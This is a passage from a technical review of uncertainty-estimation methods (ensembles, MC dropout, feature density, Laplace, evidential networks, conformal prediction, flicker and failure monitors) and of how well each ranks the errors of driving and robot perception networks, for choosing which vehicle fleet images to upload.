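Every pass in MC dropout uses a variation of one trained network. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) instead proposes training several complete networks, five by default. Each starts from different random values and sees the training data in a different order. The car runs all of them on an image and averages their probabilities.

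Training each network on a different sample of the data to make the networks disagree worsened the results. Such samples are usually drawn with replacement, so each contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks benefit from having all of them.

The method also covers quantities such as distance. Each network *m* then predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², and training minimises

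log σₘ²/2 + (*y* − μₘ)²/(2σₘ²), where *y* is the true value

A network that predicts a small variance pays heavily for a large error, while the first term penalises it for predicting a large variance everywhere. The ensemble's mean μ is the average of the μₘ, and its variance is

σ² = (1/*M*) Σ σₘ² + (1/*M*) Σ (μₘ − μ)²

The first term is the average noise the networks predict, and the second is their disagreement. If one network puts a cyclist at 20 metres and another at 24, each with a variance of 1, the total variance is 1 + 4 = 5, and most of it comes from disagreement.

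An ensemble of five networks that take 30 milliseconds each needs 150 milliseconds per image. It also needs five times the memory, and every over-the-air update is five times as large. Nguyen and colleagues left ensembles out of their satellite tests for these reasons. An operator can still run an ensemble on the server to decide which uploaded images people should label.

### Ensembles that share layers

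Several methods try to get the disagreement of an ensemble with less computation than separate networks need. The simplest is to share the early layers and give each member its own final layers. *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (2020) notes that this saves computation but that the members end up too similar.

*BatchEnsemble* (2020) shares one large matrix of weights *W* in each layer. Member *i* adds only two short lists of numbers, **r**ᵢ and **s**ᵢ, which rescale the rows and columns:

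*W*ᵢ = *W* ∘ **r**ᵢ**s**ᵢᵀ, where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while a four-member BatchEnsemble needs 1,008,000. The computer copies the image once per member and processes the copies together as one batch (*Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles*, 2024). BatchEnsemble saves memory, but the computer still does each member's arithmetic.

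It is doubtful that BatchEnsemble's members differ enough to be useful. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained networks on photographs of animals and vehicles, then showed them pictures of house numbers, which should cause a lot of disagreement among members. The disagreement, measured by a quantity closely related to mutual information, was 0.277 for a deep ensemble, 0.122 for MC dropout and 0.010 for BatchEnsemble. In a second test, on handwritten digits, the BatchEnsemble members' weights were almost identical. The networks were small and briefly trained, and Zamyatin and colleagues acknowledge that BatchEnsemble's creators had reported better results with larger ones.

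Two other designs reduce the computation. *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* proposes MIMO, which trains one network to process several images at once and give a separate answer for each. At run time the car feeds it several copies of the same image, so the answers act as an ensemble. The members share every layer except the first and last. *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) replaces several large networks with small independent ones. In comparisons by *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library, MIMO needed less than 2% more computation than a single network, and Packed-Ensembles needed about a quarter as much as a deep ensemble.

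Methods that need less computation or memory than a deep ensemble do not always outperform a single network. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) tested how well several methods distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images. For networks trained on ImageNet, deep ensembles did slightly better than a single network, while MIMO, Packed-Ensembles, BatchEnsemble and MC dropout all did slightly worse. With a smaller set of images, MIMO and Packed-Ensembles did better than the deep ensemble.

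### Distance and density in feature space

Other methods run the network once and check whether the image resembles the training data. They compare features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. Two images with similar features give the last layer nearly the same input, even if their pixels differ.

DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) works in two stages. After training, engineers run the training images through the network and record their features. For each class *c*, they calculate the mean μ_c and the covariance Σ_c, which describes how the features vary together. On the road, the car calculates how common the features **f** of a new image are:

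*q*(**f**) = Σ π_c · *N*(**f**; μ_c, Σ_c)

Here π_c is the share of training images in class *c* and *N* is the normal density. A low value of *q* means few training images had similar features, so the trigger should fire. With 512 features, each class needs a 512 × 512 table of about 262,000 numbers, which is small compared with a network of tens of millions of weights.

SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) measures uncertainty by the distance to a central point for each class.

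These methods fail if the network gives an unfamiliar object familiar features. A network that learned to separate cars from bicycles by size may give a three-wheeled delivery vehicle the features of a car, and the vehicle's density will then be high. SNGP and DDU therefore restrict how much each layer can stretch or compress differences between images, which usually means retraining the network. Even then, the score measures novelty and can miss errors on familiar kinds of images.

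The time a single pass takes also varies. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) compared methods on photographs of dog breeds, using a data-centre processor. DUQ ran the test in 52 seconds, as fast as an ordinary network, but took almost seven times as long to train. DAEDL, which uses the density of features, took 264 seconds for the test.

Lee and colleagues' method for the drone belongs to this group. It keeps the trained detector and calculates uncertainty with Gaussian processes, which compare inputs by how the network's output would respond to small changes in its weights. A single Gaussian process for all the training data would be far too slow, so they divide the data into clusters and use a small process for each. Each new image then needs only the process for its own cluster. The drone has to carry training data, and the method required 8 GB of memory.

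### Last-layer Laplace approximations

Training produces a single value for each weight, although other values might have fitted the data almost as well. The Laplace approximation estimates the range of these other values from the shape of the loss around the trained network. If changing a weight raises the loss sharply, the data determined it well. If the loss hardly changes, the weight could have been quite different, and predictions that depend on it are uncertain. In symbols, the plausible weights **w** follow a normal distribution,

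**w** ~ *N*(**ŵ**, *H*⁻¹),

where **ŵ** are the trained weights and *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

*Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) notes that the Laplace approximation requires no retraining but that the Hessian is hard to compute. A common solution is to treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. With 512 features and 10 classes, that layer has 5,120 weights, and its full Hessian has 26 million entries. A standard approximation, Kronecker factoring, replaces the Hessian with one 512 × 512 matrix and one 10 × 10 matrix, which together have about 262,000 entries.

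The car runs the network once and then applies several sets of last-layer weights to the same features. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) uses 20 sets. Each set requires one small matrix multiplication, so the calculation takes little longer than an ordinary pass.

This makes the method attractive for a fleet whose network is already in service. However, it does not account for uncertainty in the features. If the earlier layers discard the difference between a delivery vehicle and a car, no set of last-layer weights can recover it.

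Applying the Laplace approximation to more of the network does not necessarily make it reliable. Lee and colleagues trained networks to predict the forces in one robot's joints, then tested them on other robots using a measure that penalises large errors made with small stated uncertainty. In one transfer, the Laplace approximation scored 123, MC dropout 22, an ensemble 8 and their own method 1.4 (lower is better).

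### Evidential networks

An evidential network learns to output its own epistemic uncertainty. For each class *k*, it outputs a positive number αₖ, which engineers interpret as the evidence for that class. With *K* classes and a total *S* = Σ αₖ, the probability of class *k* is αₖ/*S* and the uncertainty is *K*/*S*.

Suppose the classes are red, amber and green. Values of 1, 1 and 1 give each colour a probability of one third and an uncertainty of 1, which is the result for a light unlike anything in the training data. Values of 100, 100 and 100 give the same probabilities but an uncertainty of 0.01, which is the result for a light that resembles many training examples whose colour was impossible to predict. A single pass therefore appears to distinguish a lack of similar training data from noise in that data, with almost no additional computation.

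Epistemic uncertainty is difficult to learn because the training data contain no examples of the correct value. A label records that a light was red, but not how uncertain the network should have been. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, proved that common ways of training networks to estimate epistemic uncertainty do not reward them for representing it accurately.

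Their main example is a coin with an unknown probability of heads. The learner outputs a distribution over possible probabilities, and its loss is the average loss over that distribution. Suppose it gives 0.5 and 0.9 equal weight. With squared error, the loss is (0.25 + 0.01)/2 = 0.13 for heads and (0.25 + 0.81)/2 = 0.53 for tails. If it instead outputs 0.7 with complete certainty, the loss is lower whichever side comes up, at 0.09 for heads and 0.49 for tails. A learner trained on two heads in three tosses will therefore output 2/3 with complete certainty, just as it would after two million heads in three million tosses.

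In practice, designers of evidential networks add a penalty that discourages certainty, so the uncertainty depends on the size of the penalty as well as on what the network has learned. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) goes further, arguing that these networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and that where they work well, they do so despite estimating epistemic uncertainty poorly.

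Evidential methods have had mixed results in tests. In the ImageNet benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), two of them did worse than an ordinary network at picking out likely errors and were among the worst at recognising unfamiliar images. But in a particle-physics study, *Evidential Deep Learning for Uncertainty Quantification and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Jet Identification* (2025), evidential networks recognised unfamiliar inputs better than ensembles and MC dropout did, and were ten times faster. The theory doesn't guarantee that the score will work, so operators would have to test an evidential trigger on their own data.

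### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the network's probabilities into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The standard procedure is:

- take *n* labelled images that the network did not train on
- for each image, calculate 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct class
- sort these values and find the one at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, which becomes the limit *q*
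- for a new image, include every class with 1 − *p* ≤ *q*.

With 999 images, *q* is the 900th smallest value. Suppose it is 0.7. A traffic light with probabilities of 0.90 for red, 0.08 for amber and 0.02 for green gets the set {red}. A light with 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 gets {red, amber}. A trigger can upload every image whose set contains more than one class. The car needs to store only *q*, and the comparison takes almost no time.

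The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the labelled images and the new one is equally likely. This holds if all of them are independent random draws from the same conditions, but a fleet's conditions change as seasons pass, cameras age and the operator enters new countries. Successive images of one street are also nearly identical, so 999 images from a few drives contain much less information than 999 from separate drives. If the operator calculates *q* from images that an uncertainty trigger uploaded, those images are unusually difficult and do not represent ordinary driving.

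Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over all images. If 5% of the images were taken at night and the sets contain the right answer for only half of these, a rate of 92% in daylight still gives 90% overall. Hofman and colleagues tested this on images of mouse bones that several people had labelled. The sets reached the guaranteed 90% on average, but only 74% to 79% of individual images met that standard, depending on the method.

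Conformal prediction also does not correct the network's confident errors. If the network assigns a 99% probability of green to a red light, the prediction set is {green}. The method is more useful for choosing a threshold with a known error rate than for finding uncertainty that the network's probabilities do not reflect.

### Scoring fewer images, or scoring them later

Slower methods of computing uncertainty are possible because a trigger doesn't steer the vehicle. Its score can arrive a minute late and still be useful, provided the car has kept the recording.

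The car can score only a subset of its images. At 10 images a second, the ordinary passes occupy the computer for 300 milliseconds of every second. Ten dropout passes on one image per second add another 300 milliseconds, so the computer is busy 60% of the time. But the car can miss brief events, because an object visible for half a second has a 50% chance of appearing in a scored image.

The car could also save a clip and score it later, when its computer has spare capacity. A 30-second clip contains 300 images, which take 90 seconds to score at ten passes each. The car could do this for a few clips while parked, but not for everything it records, because an hour of driving would need three hours of computing. It would also need enough storage to hold the clips until they are scored.

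The car can also use a fast uncertainty score to decide which images get a slower one. If it uses the softmax score to select 5% of the images for ten more passes, the extra time averages only 15 milliseconds per image. However, the fast score can miss images that the slower one would catch. If the network in use assigns 99% probability to a light being green, its softmax uncertainty is too low to trigger the ensemble, even if other members would assign a high probability to red. Running the slower score on a small random share of the remaining images would recover some of these cases.

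### Object detectors and flicker across frames

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class, a confidence and four coordinates. Its uncertainty has at least two parts, class uncertainty (what the object is) and box uncertainty (where it is). The scores described above measure class uncertainty for each box. For box uncertainty, the detector can output a variance for each coordinate, trained with the formula that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use for predicting quantities. When a cyclist is half hidden behind a van, the detector may be certain of the class but very uncertain about the box's right edge.

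MC dropout and ensembles need an extra step for detectors. Each pass produces its own list of boxes, so the car has to match overlapping boxes across passes before it can compare them. The matching also helps indicate whether an object exists. If a pedestrian appears in only six of ten passes, the detector is uncertain whether the pedestrian is there, even if all six boxes have high confidence.

Detectors usually discard boxes below some confidence, for example 50%, before passing the list to the rest of the car's software. A trigger that reads only the final list cannot react to a pedestrian detected with 30% confidence, so it should read the list before the detector discards any boxes. Even then, a single pass gives no score to an object that the detector missed completely.

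Flicker, a brief change in how the detector reports an object, is another sign of uncertainty, and measuring it takes little extra computation. At 10 images a second, a real pedestrian cannot disappear for a tenth of a second and return. If the detector finds the pedestrian in images 1, 2, 4 and 5 but not in image 3, at least one of its answers is wrong. The same applies when a vehicle's label changes from van to truck and back. The car already runs the detector on every image, so it needs only a tracker to link the boxes that belong to the same object, and can then count the gaps and label changes.

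This method uses small changes in viewpoint and lighting between images in place of the random changes in MC dropout. The trigger will upload some false alarms, such as when a pedestrian passes behind a lamp post. It will also miss any error that persists, such as a pedestrian the detector never finds.

### Networks that output a path or an action

Some networks predict where other road users will go, or directly output what the car or robot should do. A simple uncertainty score for them is the spread of several sampled plans. If **a**ₕ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the position at step *h* in plan *n*, and **ā**ₕ is the average position at that step, then for *N* plans of *L* steps:

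spread = (1/*NL*) Σ Σ ‖**a**ₕ⁽ⁿ⁾ − **ā**ₕ‖²

The spread of the sampled plans is hard to interpret because more than one plan can be correct. At a junction where a car can turn left or right, half the samples may go left and half right. The spread is then large even though the network has learned the junction well.

*Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (Marvi, Rist and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an evidential network that predicts several possible paths for each road user, an uncertainty for every position along each path, and an uncertainty about the paths' probabilities. The method averages the position uncertainties over each path and scales them by the uncertainty about the probabilities, which gives one score per road user. A prediction takes 5.6 milliseconds, almost nine times faster than with MC dropout or an ensemble. Bengs and colleagues'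 objection to evidential training also applies here.

Robots increasingly use generative policies, networks that draw a short sequence of actions at random from a learned distribution. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether these sequences agree over time. Suppose a robot plans 16 steps, carries out 8 and plans again. Steps 9 to 16 of the old plan cover the same period as steps 1 to 8 of the new one, so the monitor can compare the two distributions of actions. A robot that switches between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, which is a form of flicker in plans instead of boxes, may hit it. The monitor raises no alarm if the robot consistently prefers the left, even if other robots would go right.

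Engineers need only recordings of successful runs to set up Sentinel. The consistency check cannot detect a robot that repeats the same useless movement, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, to check whether the robot is making progress. That model's output is not a measure of the robot's own uncertainty.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, which likewise learns from successful runs. It reduces the policy's inputs and outputs to a single number that rises when they become unusual, then uses conformal prediction to set the threshold. This suits a new robot with few recorded failures. But an unusual situation is not always a failure, and the conformal threshold again assumes that new runs resemble the earlier ones.

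*SAFE* (2025) is a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. It reads the model's internal features and outputs a score for how likely the task is to fail. Training it requires recordings of both successful and failed runs. Patterns of success and failure in the features were similar across tasks, and the detector also worked on tasks it was not trained on. This matters for a fleet of general-purpose robots because nobody can collect failures for every task in advance. The model already computes the features, so this kind of detector does not need to sample actions repeatedly. However, a failure that leaves no trace in the features will not raise the score.

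### Costs and weaknesses of the methods

The times below assume 30 milliseconds per pass and no parallel processing. They include the ordinary pass.

| Method | Time per image | Extra memory | New training needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score with temperature scaling | 30 ms | One number | No | Can be very confident far from the training data |
| MC dropout, 10 passes | 300 ms | Almost none | Only if the network lacks dropout | Score depends on the dropout rate |
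| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 150 ms | Four more networks | Yes, five networks | Computation, memory and size of updates |
| BatchEnsemble, 4 members | Up to 120 ms | About 1% for large layers | Yes | Members may be nearly identical |
| MIMO | Just over 30 ms | Small | Yes | May be no better than a single network |
| Feature density (DDU) | Just over 30 ms | One mean and covariance per class | Usually | Unfamiliar objects can have familiar features |
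| Last-layer Laplace | Just over 30 ms | Two matrices | No | Treats the features as certain |
| Evidential network | About 30 ms | Almost none | Yes | Training does not reward accurate epistemic uncertainty |
| Conformal prediction | About 30 ms | One number | No, but needs labelled images | Assumes that new images resemble the labelled ones |
| Flicker across frames | 30 ms plus tracking | Recent detections | No | Misses errors that persist |
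| Spread of sampled plans | Grows with the number of plans | The sampled plans | No | Several correct plans look like uncertainty |
| Failure detector on internal features (SAFE) | Just over 30 ms | One additional detector | Only the detector | Needs recorded failures |

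## How well uncertainty ranks a network's errors

Researchers test premise 2, that high-scoring inputs contain errors far more often than others, by running a network on labelled data, marking each prediction as right or wrong, and checking whether the wrong ones have higher scores. Whether a score passes depends a good deal on the measure they use.

### Measures of ranking

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction:

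AUROC = *P*(*u*(error) > *u*(correct)), where a tie counts as half

A score unrelated to errors has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are.

Risk-coverage curves come from research on systems that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of predictions the system accepts because their uncertainty is below a threshold, and risk is the error rate among the accepted predictions. If the uncertainty score ranks errors well, risk falls as the system accepts fewer predictions. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

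AURC also depends on how many errors the network makes. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) give an example in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the correct class, had a higher AUROC than MC dropout on two collections of small photographs. But training with dropout had made the classifier more accurate, and MC dropout had the better AURC.

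For a fleet, the most important measure is error recall, the share of all errors that the cars upload at a fixed upload rate. If *b* is the share of frames uploaded, π the overall error rate and *R* the error recall, then:

- share of uploads that contain an error = π*R*/*b*
- error rate among the frames left behind = π(1 − *R*)/(1 − *b*)

*Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on reviewing language models' answers, gives the formula for the error rate among the frames left behind. It points out that this rate and recall determine each other once π and *b* are fixed. A developer who reports improvements in both is therefore reporting the same improvement twice.

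### A million frames

As in the earlier example, 10,000 of a million frames (single camera images) contain an error. This time the cars can upload 20,000 frames, and 4,000 of the frames the trigger selects contain an error.

| | Random upload | Uncertainty trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Errors uploaded | 200 | 4,000 |
| Share of uploads that contain an error | 1% | 20% |
| Share of all errors uploaded | 2% | 40% |
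| Errors left behind | 9,800 | 6,000 |
| Error rate among frames left behind | 1% | 0.61% |

The trigger finds errors at 20 times the rate of random upload, but it misses 6,000 of the 10,000 errors, although the budget had room for all of them. An operator who wants more training examples than random upload would supply will care most about the higher rate, while one who wants to know whether the network has a dangerous fault should worry about the missed errors.

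A score with a higher AUROC can lead the cars to upload fewer errors. Suppose there are 10,000 errors, and score A ranks 4,000 of them above every correct prediction but ranks the other 6,000 no differently from correct predictions. Its AUROC is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, and the cars upload about 4,100 errors. Score B spreads all 10,000 errors evenly among the most uncertain fifth of the correct predictions. Its AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, but the cars upload only about 960 errors because that fifth contains so many correct predictions.

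These are extreme cases. As a rough guide, if the scores of errors and of correct predictions follow bell curves of equal width, the 4,000 errors in the table correspond to an AUROC of 0.91, and an AUROC of 0.85 gives about 2,600 errors.

### Good calibration with poor ranking

A perfectly calibrated network's confidence can be useless for separating errors from correct predictions, as the earlier example of constant 90% confidence showed. In the million-frame example, a confidence of 99% for every frame would match the network's accuracy exactly, but the AUROC would be 0.5 and the trigger would upload about 200 errors, the same as random selection.

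Real networks can also be better calibrated without ranking their errors better. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) tested networks that assign a class to every pixel of a driving scene, using 19 kinds of image corruption. Mixtures of experts, which combine several specialised subnetworks, marked more of their wrong pixels as uncertain than ensembles did, although the ensembles were often better calibrated.

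*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), the best-known early study of uncertainty under changing conditions, tested image classifiers on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each. All the methods it compared became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images but poorly on heavily distorted ones. Ensembles degraded least, and most of their gain came from the first five members. In an illustrative test with handwritten digits, most methods were still very confident on images of a completely different kind. The study is of limited use to a fleet operator because its results are mainly about calibration and accuracy, and they don't include the share of errors that would fall above an uncertainty threshold at a fixed upload rate.

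### Plain softmax against costlier scores

Jaeger and colleagues compared rankings directly. They tested about a dozen scores on six image collections, including wildlife photographs and microscope images of tissue, under several kinds of change:

- corrupted images, for example with noise or blur
- new varieties of a known class, such as an unfamiliar breed of ape
- entirely new classes.

No published method beat plain softmax confidence across this range. Scores designed to recognise unfamiliar images did best only when the new images were very different from the training data, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles.

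Averaging the softmax over 50 dropout passes improved the ranking of errors in some cases and worsened it in others. On small, corrupted photographs from ten classes, it lowered a convolutional network's AURC from 0.093 to 0.081. With a vision transformer, it raised the AURC from 0.010 to 0.018.

Jaeger and colleagues found that mutual information, the usual epistemic score, had no advantage on new classes, where it should have had one. On wildlife photographs of new species, its AURC with the convolutional network was 0.218, worse than the 0.175 for the average entropy of the passes, the usual aleatoric score. So even if mutual information picks better training examples, an operator should not expect the uploads it selects to contain more errors.

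They also found that rounding can erase part of softmax's ranking. When a network is very confident, the computer may round its top probability to exactly 1, and all such images then tie. For the vision transformer on the ten-class photographs, this happened to 82% of images at ordinary 32-bit precision, and the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.86. At 16 bits it fell to 0.69. Calculating the softmax at 64 bits, or applying temperature scaling first, largely avoids the problem. The ties would hardly affect a trigger that uploads only the least confident 2% of images, because they occur only among the most confident images.

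The comparison has changed little since. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested 20 scores on ImageNet classifiers with five architectures. Each network was tested under 77 conditions: 75 combinations of corruption and severity, a set of unusually difficult photographs, and a set of drawings and other renditions. For the three networks they report in detail, softmax had an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, and almost all the alternatives did worse. A widely used measure of distance from the training data had an AUROC of 0.42 on one network, which is worse than chance.

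Their own method, CANARY, did slightly better than softmax. It measures how far an image's features are from those of training images in the predicted class, after removing the directions in which features vary most, because softmax already reflects much of that information. It then combines this distance with the softmax confidence. On a version of AURC that corrects for the network's accuracy, CANARY matched or improved on softmax in 382 of 385 cases. The largest gain in average AUROC among the three networks was from 0.832 to 0.841. Under the bell-curve approximation, the uploads in the million-frame example would then include about 150 more of the network's errors. The method needs little computing time but stores about 0.6 GB of training features.

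Adding feature distance to an uncertainty score can also make the ranking worse. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a combination of softmax confidence and entropy had an AUROC of 0.923 for a ten-class image classifier. Including the distance between features reduced it to 0.881. Combining confidence and entropy did not help either, because they ranked the images almost identically. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier work and likewise concludes that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at detecting errors.

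For classification, an operator should start with softmax and switch to a score that needs more compute only if it beats softmax on the fleet's own data. An AUROC of 0.85 supports premise 2, but many errors could still fall below the threshold.

### An ensemble or a larger network

Ensembles often improve both accuracy and uncertainty estimates. The usual explanation is that their members disagree on unfamiliar images. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested whether this disagreement provides any benefit that a larger single network could not (*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, 2022).

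Abe and colleagues first compared familiar images with images from a different source. The ensemble members disagreed more on the unfamiliar images, as expected, but each member was also more uncertain on its own. Among images with the same average uncertainty per member, disagreement was nearly identical for familiar and unfamiliar images. If disagreement were a separate sign of unfamiliarity, it should have been higher for the unfamiliar ones.

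They then compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network of about the same overall quality. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a small single network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set, so the ensemble and the wider network helped with mostly the same images.

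Ovadia and colleagues had found that doubling the number of filters in single networks brought no improvement on moderately or heavily distorted images. The two studies are compatible, because Abe and colleagues chose a wider network that matched the ensemble's performance, and the networks with doubled filters did not. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

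For a car, this makes the ensemble hard to justify by its disagreement alone. If the onboard computer has room for four networks, the operator should also test one larger network that fits in the same space. It may make fewer errors, and its softmax score may be just as useful as the ensemble's disagreement.

### Object detectors and the errors that get no score

An object that a detector misses gets no score of its own, so the scores on the reported boxes can rank only some of the detector's errors.

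Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied wrong detections of cars in data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They trained ensembles of four detectors on two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. One of their scores rises when the members disagree about a box's position and size. Its AUROC fell with distance, from 0.915 to 0.845 on KITTI and from 0.729 to 0.655 on nuScenes. Wrong detections also became much more common, on KITTI from 34% of nearby detections to 76% of distant ones.

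In rain, a score based on the members' confidence ranked errors about as well as in clear weather, with an AUROC of 0.856 compared with 0.844. But at the same threshold, the average share of accepted detections per frame that were wrong rose from 9% to 17%. AUROC does not reflect this change because it does not depend on how common errors are or how they are spread over frames. A trigger with that threshold would therefore leave behind a larger proportion of errors in rain.

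Neither result includes cars that the ensemble missed, because a car without a predicted box has no score. On nuScenes, the ensemble's detections matched only 40% of the annotated cars, which include distant and mostly hidden ones.

Consecutive frames also show nearly the same scene, so the thousands of frames in the data provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Patel and Jung calculate that testing a threshold requires at least 368 independent recordings per condition to show, at their chosen level of certainty, that at most 1% of accepted detections are wrong. Their nuScenes test data had about 67 recordings, 9 to 12 of them in rain.

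Researchers can include missed objects by scoring whole frames. *LFA* (2026) counts a frame as an error if the detector misses any object in it. Earlier work used a frame's average precision, which can stay high when the detector misses a pedestrian but correctly detects many cars.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) tested how well several methods identify images in which YOLOv8, a common object detector, misses a person. The best method adapted from detecting unfamiliar images had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. A separate predictor, trained on examples of the detector's failures, reached 0.93, and 0.80 on images with unusual weather or artistic styles. Setting aside the images this predictor flagged, which included 5% of the good ones, cut the share of people missed in the remaining images from 36% to about 16%. On images with bad weather, the share fell only from 34%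 to 29%. The methods that scored poorly measured unfamiliarity, so the result does not show how well the detector's own confidence would have done.

### Pixels, patches and whole images

Segmentation networks classify every pixel, so each wrong pixel has an uncertainty score. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested several uncertainty methods on street scenes and measured how many of the wrong pixels each method marked as uncertain.

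| Method | Wrong pixels marked uncertain | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 76.2% | 59 ms |
| Averaging over altered copies of the image | 81.3% | 203 ms |
| MC dropout | 80.2% | 656 ms |

The methods that needed more computation caught four or five percentage points more of the errors than a single pass did. But averaging over altered copies of an image also spread uncertainty over more of the image, and any method can catch more errors by marking more pixels as uncertain. A fair comparison would have every method mark the same number of pixels. MC dropout took 11 times as long as a single pass, so even if its whole advantage were real, a car might do better using the single pass to score 11 times as many images.

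A trigger usually uploads whole images or clips rather than pixels, and the best uncertainty method can depend on which unit is used. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) measured the share of errors that methods caught when a reviewer could check 20% of the material. Changing the unit of review, for example from pixels to patches, reversed the methods' ranking in 62.9% of the settings tested. In one case, the same method caught 46% of errors with fixed blocks and 80% with freely placed patches. The images were medical, but a fleet operator has the same reason to test a score on the unit that the cars will upload.

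### Predicted paths and driving failures

Networks that output a steering angle or a path often have no softmax score, but an ensemble or dropout may give them an uncertainty score. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this in a driving simulator with DAVE-2, a small network that steers from camera images. They made the car leave the track 265 times by adding darkness, rain, snow or fog, or by using badly trained versions of the network. A monitor raised an alarm when the uncertainty exceeded a threshold set during normal sunny driving.

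The results below are averages over warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure. Recall is the share of failures with a warning, and precision is the share of warnings that preceded a failure.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| MC dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle, which measures how unfamiliar the image is | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |

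This is the best result for an uncertainty score among the driving studies here, and a small ensemble achieved it with little compute. But the conditions were favourable, because heavy snow changes the entire image and the network had learned only sunny driving. In milder weather, the ensemble of five predicted 70% of failures three seconds ahead.

The precision would also be far lower than 78% on real roads. At the threshold used for the ensemble of five, false alarms were expected in 0.1% of normal one-second periods, or 3.6 times an hour. If a car failed once in 1,000 hours, the fleet would upload about 3,600 false alarms for each failure, which may be acceptable for a trigger.

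Uncertainty scores have worked less well for predicted paths. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports a correlation between uncertainty and error size of 0.34 for MC dropout and 0.33 for an ensemble. At that strength, a linear relationship accounts for only about 12% of the variation in error size.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) studied VAD, a network that plans a car's path directly from camera images. They counted a frame as a failure if the planned path averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it led to a collision that the driver avoided. Of 5,119 test frames, 31.4% were failures. Scores based on how unusual the network's internal features were identified these failures little or no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to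 0.53.

Monitors trained on labelled failures did much better. One that used the planner's internal features reached 0.84, and one that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.90. Adding the internal features to the second monitor did not help. When Advani and colleagues set aside the 20% of frames that the second monitor rated riskiest, the failure rate in the rest fell to 17.1%. The frames set aside therefore contained about 57% of all failures, compared with 64% for a perfect ranking. About 89% of the frames set aside were failures, less than three times the overall rate. A factor of 20, as in the million-frame example, is possible only when errors are rare.

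Part of the high AUROC came from detecting difficult situations. The planner often chose the wrong heading in turns but rarely on straight roads, so the driving command alone (such as "turn left") predicted heading errors with an AUROC of 0.80. Within sharp curves, all the monitors performed close to chance. The same effect can arise whenever a test mixes easy and hard conditions. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026), one image classifier's error rate ranged from 24.7% with slightly changed brightness to 93.0% with severe noise. A score that only separated noisy images from the others would look like a good error detector on the mixture, but it would not show which noisy images the network had classified correctly.

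The monitors were also worse at detecting one of the errors that matter most, planned paths that came within a metre of another vehicle or a pedestrian. None had an AUROC above 0.71 for these paths.

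## From a score to an upload

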